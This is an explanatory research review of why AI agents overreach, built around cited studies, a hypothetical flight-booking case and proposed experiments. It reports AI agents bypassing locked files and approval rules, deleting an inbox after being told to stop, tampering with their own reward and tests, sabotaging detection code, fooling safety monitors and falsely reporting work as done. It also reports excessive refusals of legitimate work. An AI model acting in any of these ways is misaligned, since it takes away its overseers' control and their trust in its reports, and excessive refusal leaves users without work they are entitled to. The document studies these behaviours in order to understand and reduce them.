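Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplied a score for small changes by a score for working code, so a tiny edit that broke the program got little reward. The trained model's edits were about half as large, whichever model had written the original code. More of them also passed the tests, except when Olmo3 was editing its own code. The reward would have discouraged style changes, hedges and attempts to impress alike, so its success shows that the model could learn restraint but gives very little evidence about why it lacked restraint before.

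### Rewarding questions

Several teams have trained models to ask before acting. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) criticizes developers for training models mainly to answer questions and seldom to judge when they should ask one. *SpeakRL* (2025) and similar projects start from the same criticism. *SpeakRL* reports that rewarding useful questions raised task success and shortened conversations, presumably because an early question can save several rounds of correction.

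In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) ran the fullest test in software. They took real bug reports and removed details such as error messages or the expected behaviour. On 700 of these, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full report to 23.7% with the details removed. They then trained a small model to ask questions on the agent's behalf, rewarding it for requesting information that was likely to help and that a user could realistically supply.

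The agent fixed about 37% of the bugs whether the trained model or GPT-5 asked the questions. The trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug, and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't help and sometimes hurt, because the answers gave the agent irrelevant material to read.

This training should reduce overreach if agents overstep because they lack information. But Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted fixed bugs and questions, not out-of-scope actions. Their model also asked all its questions before it started work. An agent that runs into a locked file two hours into a job needs a different skill, which is recognising that it should stop. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment, agents often asked only after they had overstepped.

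Merely telling a model to ask can go wrong in the other direction. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training therefore ties the reward for asking to whether the query really is ambiguous. It also scores each question by how much the user's reply helps:

value of a question = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

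If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the question scores about 1.4 on this scale. A question scores zero if the reply leaves that probability unchanged. The trained model outperformed a larger model on three question-answering benchmarks, but again nobody counted how often it overreached.

Other parts of training may work against this reward. Fein and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. If reward models react to an agent's questions as they do to hedged answers, a developer could reward questions in one part of training and discourage them in another. Unlike the bias toward agreement, the bias against hedging shrank when Fein and colleagues removed its direction.

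### Whether users say no

When an agent asks before acting, this prevents an overstep only if the user says no. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent followed a script of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action separately, a second left the decisions to a reviewing model, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

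The group with standing rules stopped the least overreach. About 60% of the overreaching actions in this group went through, compared with about 40% when people had to approve each action separately and 46% when the model decided. Participants in the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they usually said yes. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

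If participants approved actions without much thought, training an agent to ask would change who is responsible for the overstep more than how often it happens. But some participants may have been glad of the extra help, and an action the user has approved is arguably no longer overreach. Because the actions were scripted and simulated, the experiment can't show how carefully people would decide with their own money and messages, or what an agent would learn from their answers. If users nearly always say yes, an agent rewarded for predicting those answers might reasonably learn that asking is unnecessary.

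### Checking the finished work

If agents seek to look successful, a grader that reliably catches missing work should reduce early stopping, false reports, and additions that mainly serve to make a result look impressive. This is that view's most distinctive prediction, because the other views give little reason to expect better checking to reduce overreach.

No training experiment described here tests this prediction directly. Prompt experiments show that telling an agent what the grader will read can change its behaviour, as it did for gpt-oss-120b in the secret-number task, but this differs from training the agent under a better grader.

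A better grader is also hard to build. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A grader with the same weakness would reward an agent for justifying an overstep well, so training could improve the agent's justifications without reducing its oversteps.

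### Stating limits

Scope statements and written rules can sharply reduce overreach without retraining. Qu and colleagues showed this with paired prompts, and Lim and Neo showed it with locked files. The evidence on extra edits is more mixed.

Zhu and colleagues asked models to fix a function, then repeated the request with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 points, so the models didn't reduce the excess by leaving work unfinished. About two-thirds of the excess remained, whereas one might expect the instruction to remove most of it if the models had simply misunderstood what users wanted.

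Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, found that asking for the smallest possible edit did not reliably make their models' edits smaller or more successful. The tasks may explain the difference. The bugs in Zhu and colleagues' study usually needed a change of one or two tokens, so it was fairly clear what to leave alone. Zhong and colleagues' edits came from real software updates, where a model has to work out how much change the new behaviour requires.

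More reasoning doesn't replace a clear limit. When Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on one small program at five levels of reasoning effort, it kept refactoring at every level. At higher levels, it more often deleted code it had added earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others.

Broad instructions can help with more than edit size. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a prompt that told the model to do the task exactly as described, to stop and ask about anything unclear, and not to work around failures. With this prompt, the model almost always avoided irreversible operations in a suite of more than 100 coding tasks. That result fits the unclear-limits view, but it would also fit a model that had learned to please, since the prompt makes clear what the user likes.

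An agent can still fail to follow an instruction unless the software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What Anthropic changed in Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best example of training that reduced reckless actions in a large model, but it is also one of the least explained. Anthropic says the early versions that caused the severe incidents predated "some of our most effective training interventions". The company adjusted the training several times with these incidents in mind and considers the final model greatly improved, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

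One test suggests that this improvement did not come from giving up on tasks. Anthropic placed the model partway through a difficult task on a computer simulated by another model. The model was under time pressure and had nobody to consult, and the easy solutions had destructive side effects. The final version acted destructively in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective, for example by abandoning the task too soon, in another 0.5%. Both rates were lower than those of the early version and the other Claude models tested.

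The model may have become too cautious in other areas. In a separate test of how well it followed Anthropic's principles, the most common fault in its lowest-scoring conversations was excessive caution, such as refusing to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product. It also refused 18% of requests for help with AI safety research, compared with 12% for Opus 4.6. No evidence links either result to the training against reckless actions.

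Anthropic doesn't say which interventions were effective. According to the system card, staff sometimes fixed training problems after internal monitoring had flagged suspicious activity in the model, but they never used those internal signals directly as a reward. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model adds that, before training, the company screened tasks for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between what the prompt asked and what the reward favoured. The company found and fixed many problems but missed some, and it has not measured how much the screening helped.

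As a backup, Anthropic used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a normally unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it's less likely to learn the behaviour as a general habit. The company removed some commercially sensitive passages from the public report, so outsiders can't attribute the drop in reckless actions to any one intervention.

On the completion view, screening for mismatched rewards would be a natural remedy. If a task forbids using the network but rewards an answer that requires it, fixing the task removes an incentive to bypass the restriction. But the same fix would also help an agent that was trying to satisfy its grader, and it would make the limits clearer. Without a comparison between models trained with and without the screening, outsiders can learn more from its use about what Anthropic suspected than about what caused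 the problem.

Later models improved further, but the same uncertainty remains. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that updated training tasks explain much of the related decline in biased reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless actions than Opus 4.7 and refused fewer reasonable requests, so reducing recklessness doesn't have to increase needless refusals. But a measure of refusals could easily leave out the needless questions and early stopping that pilot users complained of.

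A lower score can also mislead if the training resembled the test. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training that reduced agentic misalignment (harmful choices by a model acting as an agent) on the test that measured it, but did not improve the results of separate audits. Training the model to explain why some actions were better than others worked more broadly than demonstrations of good behaviour. Anthropic says its tests of Mythos Preview used different prompts and scenario designs from the training, which makes those scores less likely to mislead in this way.

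### Remedies that could identify a cause

To help identify the cause of overeagerness, a change to training or instructions must weaken one suspected cause and leave the others alone. It must not reward or punish overreach directly, because it will then work whatever the cause. This rules out penalties on extra edits and most preference data about unrequested work as tests of the cause.

Training a model not to agree with users' errors comes closest to a clean test of the sycophancy view. Developers could use examples like those of Wei and colleagues, which concern only whether a claim is true and contain no files, tools or tasks. They would first confirm that the model had become less likely to accept users' errors, then count its out-of-scope actions. They would also give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on neutral questions, because any further training might change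 how much an agent does. If out-of-scope actions fell only in the first copy, the sycophancy view would have much better support than it has now.

Better checking could also test the view that agents seek to look successful. One copy of a model would train under a grader that often misses unfinished work, and another under a grader that rarely misses it. Neither grader would deduct points for additions or bypasses. If the second copy also stopped adding showy extras, the other views could not easily account for the change.

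To test whether unclear limits cause the overreach, an experimenter has to give the agent information about a limit without revealing what the user wants. For example, a note in the project could explain that a program regenerates the locked file every night, so any edits will disappear. This shows that the lock is deliberate without suggesting that an edit would annoy anyone. A second version could say only that the user hates people touching the file. An agent that had mistaken the lock for a fault should respond to either note, while one that mainly tries to please should respond more to the second. The first note also makes the edit less useful, so the experimenter would have to give the agent another reason to make it.

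Rewarding an agent for stopping is a weaker test, because it directly trains the agent to do the opposite of a bypass. It is more useful combined with training against agreement. Researchers could train four copies of one model: one with each remedy, one with both and one with neither. With 500 tasks per copy, a fall from 20% to 15% in the rate of either additions or bypasses would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. If training against agreement reduced only additions and rewarding stopping reduced only bypasses, the two habits would probably have different causes, and a developer would need both remedies.

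## How overeagerness should spread to new tasks under each view

Developers train agents mostly on work they can grade, such as coding problems with tests, but people also ask agents to sort email, book travel and chase refunds. Each view implies something about where overreach will appear in these other tasks. How far it spreads also depends on how broad a habit the agent has learned. A habit of finding a way around whatever blocks the job could carry over to booking a flight, while a habit of changing the permissions on read-only files would not.

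### One trip under four views

Suppose a consultant tells an agent, "My client meeting has moved to Friday. Can you sort out the flight?" The agent can use her email, her calendar and her company's booking system. The only Friday seat costs $340, and a manager must approve any fare above $300. The manager is away, but the approval link is in a shared inbox the agent can open. The consultant also has a hotel room booked for Thursday night, and the cancellation terms are in an old email.

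If the agent has learned to win approval, it should add things the consultant will notice, such as a better seat, a list of restaurants or an apologetic note to the client. It should add more if she is senior, sounds anxious or has praised thoroughness before. It might click the manager's link if it expects the consultant to be pleased with the ticket and not to ask how the agent got it. It should drop most of the extras if an automated process made the request and no person will read the result.

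An agent shaped by completion rewards should overstep the $300 rule, because a confirmed seat clearly completes the task, while waiting for a manager leaves it unfinished. It would click the link whether the person asking was an intern or a chief executive, polite or rude, but it would have little reason to add restaurants. If the consultant had instead asked whether the trip was worth making, the task would have no obvious end, and the pressure to overstep should be weaker.

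If the agent is trying to look successful, its behavior should depend on which parts of the job are easy to check. The consultant can see whether she has a ticket, so the agent should get that right, using the link if nobody is likely to read the log. The hotel's terms are tedious to verify, so it might skip the old email and report that the hotel is "taken care of". It would then do too much for the ticket and too little for the hotel, and its summary would hide both.

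If unclear limits are the cause, the problem is that "sort out the flight" is ambiguous. It might cover the hotel, and access to a shared inbox might seem to imply permission to use what is in it. Agents' guesses should vary with the wording of the request but not with the consultant's mood, and a booking system that required the manager's own password would stop agents from acting on the worst guesses.

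These predictions can be separated by changing one detail at a time.

| Change to the case | Winning approval | Finishing the task | Looking successful | Unclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is senior or anxious | More extras | No change | Little change | No change |
| The fare falls below $300 | Extras remain | Overreach nearly disappears | Extras and gaps remain | Mistakes about the hotel remain |
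| The hotel's terms become easy to check | No change | No change | The agent reads them | Little change |
| The user writes "change only the flight" | Fewer extras | The agent still uses the link | Fewer visible extras | The agent leaves the hotel alone |

An agent could have several of these causes at once, so a single surprising result wouldn't refute a view, though a consistent pattern across many tasks would be stronger evidence against it.

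### Overreach outside coding

Pei and colleagues tested assistants that worked with email, calendars, chat, contacts and a wallet, in ten areas of life. In every area, more than half of the responses that annotators rejected were premature or excessive. The share of all responses that annotators called excessive ranged from 11.9% for health to 18.6% for social life, and was 15.8% for both travel and work.

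The cause of the excess is evidently not confined to code. The similarity between areas is weaker evidence of a general habit than it would otherwise be, because one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, created all the scenarios. The differences between areas are also hard to interpret. Agents took an action in 5.6% of health responses and 22.4% of social ones, which might show caution about health or only reflect which actions the scenarios made available.

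Pei and colleagues also sorted the scenarios by the kind of need, including blockages, in which the person could not continue something they were doing. If obstacles drive overreach, blockages should have produced the most excess. Excess was 13.9% for blockages, compared with 16.1% when the person lacked something needed for a future activity, 15.3% when they could gain an optional benefit, and 13.7% when there was a risk to avert. This counts only slightly against the completion view, because the obstacle was in the person's way and nobody had given the agent a job to finish.

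Annotators rejected some responses that came at the right time. Among these, reminders tended to do too little and completed actions too much. The view that agents seek to look successful predicts both faults, but it also predicts that they depend on how easily someone can check the work, which the scenarios didn't vary.

The main evidence on this question is still informal. In Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, the problems occurred mostly on large, difficult tasks that were hard to check and weren't ordinary software engineering. On conceptual and writing tasks, the agents often seemed to barely try. This suggests that as agents take on work that no program can grade, skipped work may become a bigger problem than overreach.

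Greenblatt also noticed that the agent often made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, but was much more likely to do the work after even a hint from a human user. An agent that seeks the user's approval would behave this way, but so would one that had simply learned to follow instructions from users and not from reviewers.

In April 2026, he thought it about 70% likely that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the agents of that time as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about what good work is. If overselling fades on checkable work and persists elsewhere, his account of the cause will be more plausible, though the pattern could also arise because developers tend to start by fixing what they can measure.

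### From sycophancy to tampering

The most direct test of whether sycophancy can spread to graver conduct is now of mainly historical interest, because the models in it are several generations old. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a sequence of tasks with flaws that let it earn reward dishonestly. The opportunities became more serious as the sequence went on:

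1. The model answered political questions from users who had revealed their leanings, and it earned reward for matching them.
2. It earned reward for flattering users in a task that involved tools.
3. It could raise its score by editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete.
4. It had access to the code that calculated its own reward, and could rewrite it. The researchers used this last situation only as a test and never trained the model on it.

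After training on the full sequence, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the rewrite. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model not to exploit the early, sycophantic tasks. This made tampering less common but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the sequence did not prevent tampering either.

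This gives the sycophancy view some support, because it is evidence that what a model learns in conversation can affect what it does with tools. A model whose training began with telling users what they wanted to hear occasionally went on to take an action that nobody had requested, and training against the early behaviour reduced the later one.

But the full sequence included the checklist, which is much closer to tampering than political agreement is, so the 45 cases don't show what sycophancy training alone would have done. When the model rewrote its own reward, it also wasn't being overeager, since this did nothing for the user, and nobody counted overeager actions such as adding extra features or bypassing locks.

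The rate of reward tampering is also tiny compared with that of ordinary overeagerness. Agents in the continuation audits tried to get around a locked file about nine times in ten. Tampering with one's own reward is much more serious than unlocking a file, so milder overreach may well spread more easily, but we can't tell from the experiment how much more easily.

### How cheating spreads

Later researchers mostly started from reward hacking instead of sycophancy. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader, such as stuffing an answer with words that would raise its score. On new tasks, the trained model tended to choose graders who knew less, and it sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. One would expect the choice of less knowledgeable graders from a model that had learned to look successful.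 However, the model learned by copying examples, so the experiment doesn't show that rewards alone would have produced the same behavior.

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues took a model trained on raw text and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used rewards to train it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew were open to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

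*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being instructed to. The loopholes included a measure that only approximated the real goal and a score that the model gave itself. This partly answers the objection that the earlier model cheated only because the researchers had told it how.

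The main outcomes in Anthropic's study included out-of-scope action but not sycophancy. The sabotage was out of scope because nobody had asked for it, but it was not overeagerness because it worked against the user's goal. Anthropic later trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward-hack, and that variant is more relevant here because it attacked an outside company to complete its assigned exercise.

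In the 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the misaligned model standard preference training on chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic ones. This is a problem for the view that habits of speech carry over into action, because the correction to the model's conversation largely failed to carry over.

Yudkowsky (2026) argues for a similar separation in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, but his evidence is his own impressions from using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. He compares the part of a model that chats and apologises to an ambassador who sincerely wants peace and doesn't know that the government is planning an invasion. If he is right, an agent's politeness or flattery would be a poor guide to what it does with a booking system, and training away the flattery might do little to change its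 actions. Denison and colleagues' retraining did reduce a later action, but one of their sycophantic tasks already involved tools, so the effect may not have had as far to spread.

Second, under inoculation prompting, where the prompt called cheating acceptable, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Cheating still earned reward, so the amount of reward can't explain the difference. The model apparently learned something different from the same behaviour when it had permission.

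Two agents could both earn reward for removing file locks, yet only one might go on to click a manager's approval link, which complicates the completion view. An agent may have learned only how to change permissions if the training task explicitly allowed it to do so. If the task forbade changing permissions but the agent was rewarded for it anyway, the agent may have learned that it can break rules to finish a job.

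### Why varied training matters

Whether overreach becomes one general habit or several local ones may depend on how varied the training is. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on language models in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

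A related account, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average level of a trait = covariance(trait, growth)

Here growth is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to grow more than outputs without it. When the trait is either present or absent and training changes the probabilities only slightly, this reduces to Shapira and colleagues' approximation.

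The equation applies even when no one rewards the trait itself. In one experiment, researchers rewarded actions only for their quality and made a trait correlate with quality. The equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very closely.

Training could reinforce overreach in the same way, because it accompanies behavior that earns reward. Suppose that when an agent works more energetically, it explores more files, passes more tests and also tends to add a settings page. Training would then make settings pages more common even if no rater liked them and no test checked for them. On a new task, the agent should add extras wherever it works energetically, including where no person will see them. None of the four views makes quite this prediction, because each explains overreach by something it achieves or by a mistake about what the user allows.

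*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a single batch of training:

gain in a behaviour's log-weight = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage (how far they score above other attempts at the same prompt), and the constant κη measures how fast the model learns. Beam's developers found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning predicted its later alignment, but some behaviours then became much more or less common. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward.

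A simplified example with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose developers can run at most 1,000 batches, and a habit's log-odds rise by 0.002 with each batch in which it helps. Every habit starts at a frequency of 5%.

| Training | Habit | Total gain in log-odds | Final frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | Local trick | 2.0 | 28% |
| Twenty kinds | Local trick for one kind | 0.1 | 5.5% |
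| Twenty kinds | General habit, with full transfer | 2.0 | 28% |
| Twenty kinds | General habit, with one-tenth transfer | 0.29 | 6.6% |

If 1,000 batches are split evenly among twenty kinds of task, the agent practices each local trick in only 50 batches, but it practices a general habit in all 1,000, provided that what it learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. If only a tenth carries over, the general habit has little advantage. This example omits that a habit grows faster as it becomes more common, which would widen the gap.

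Getting past obstacles helps with almost any long task, so completion rewards across varied training tasks should favour a general habit of doing so over tricks for particular files or tools. An unrequested addition, such as a settings page, rarely helps a task pass and has no single equivalent in travel, accounting and research. Under completion rewards, the habit of making such additions is therefore unlikely to spread to other kinds of work. But if people rate many kinds of work and like visible effort in all of them, agents could learn a general habit of adding things people will notice.

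Variety in the graders may matter even more. Suppose overstepping raises an agent's score by 0.2 in the 60% of environments where the grader misses it, and lowers it by 0.4 in the rest. An agent that always oversteps changes its average score by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04, so an agent that can't tell the graders apart does better to stay within scope. But an agent that can tell which graders will detect overstepping, and oversteps only with the others, gains 0.12 on average. Patchy monitoring would then favour a habit of working out what the grader can detect, over either general recklessness or general restraint.

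The same reasoning applies to good habits. If stopping at a real prohibition scored well in every kind of task, varied training would help that habit spread. Training in more environments gives general strategies a larger advantage over local ones, but which general strategy benefits depends on the rewards.

### Observations that would separate the predictions

Researchers have tested the wording of limits more thoroughly than any other factor. Stating a scope or a rule reduced overreach in experiments by Qu and colleagues and by Lim and Neo. In Lim and Neo's experiments, overreach scores also varied more between scenarios than between models. Almost all of this research used coding tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues included travel, finance and healthcare, and found that the choice of framework made almost no difference when every framework offered the same tools. This counts against the prediction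 that overreach on new tasks will depend on the software, though they didn't test whether clearer wording helped.

Højmark and colleagues ran a good test, in an artificial setting, of the view that agents seek to look successful. They changed what o3 believed about its grader, and the late version's behavior changed with it. Nobody has done the same with an agent that handles email or travel. An especially useful experiment would vary how easily someone can check each part of such a job, then count the oversteps and the skipped parts separately.

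The most obvious test of the approval view is missing. Chen and colleagues found that agents turned to shortcuts sooner when a user pressed harder for a better score, but that pressure also indicates what counts as finishing the task. A cleaner experiment would repeat the consultant's request and change only her seniority, mood or known taste for extras. If neither the extras nor the use of the manager's link changed, it would be hard to argue that the agent was trying to please her.

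Comparing matched tasks with and without an obstacle would test the completion view. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview didn't use matched tasks, and Zhang, Li and colleagues always left the agent a permitted way to finish the task. Removing that option in half of their tasks would show whether overreach rises, and repeating the comparison with different users would show whether the increase is the same for all of them.

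No study described here has tested how task variety in training affects overreach itself. Researchers could train one copy of a model on a single kind of coding task and another on twenty kinds, with the same number of batches and the same share of tasks in which bypassing a limit is rewarded. Both copies would then attempt email and travel tasks that neither had seen. If overreach is a set of tricks specific to the training tasks, both copies should mostly leave the manager's link alone. If varied training produces a general habit, the second copy should use the link more often, even if it leaves locked files alone at least as often as the first.
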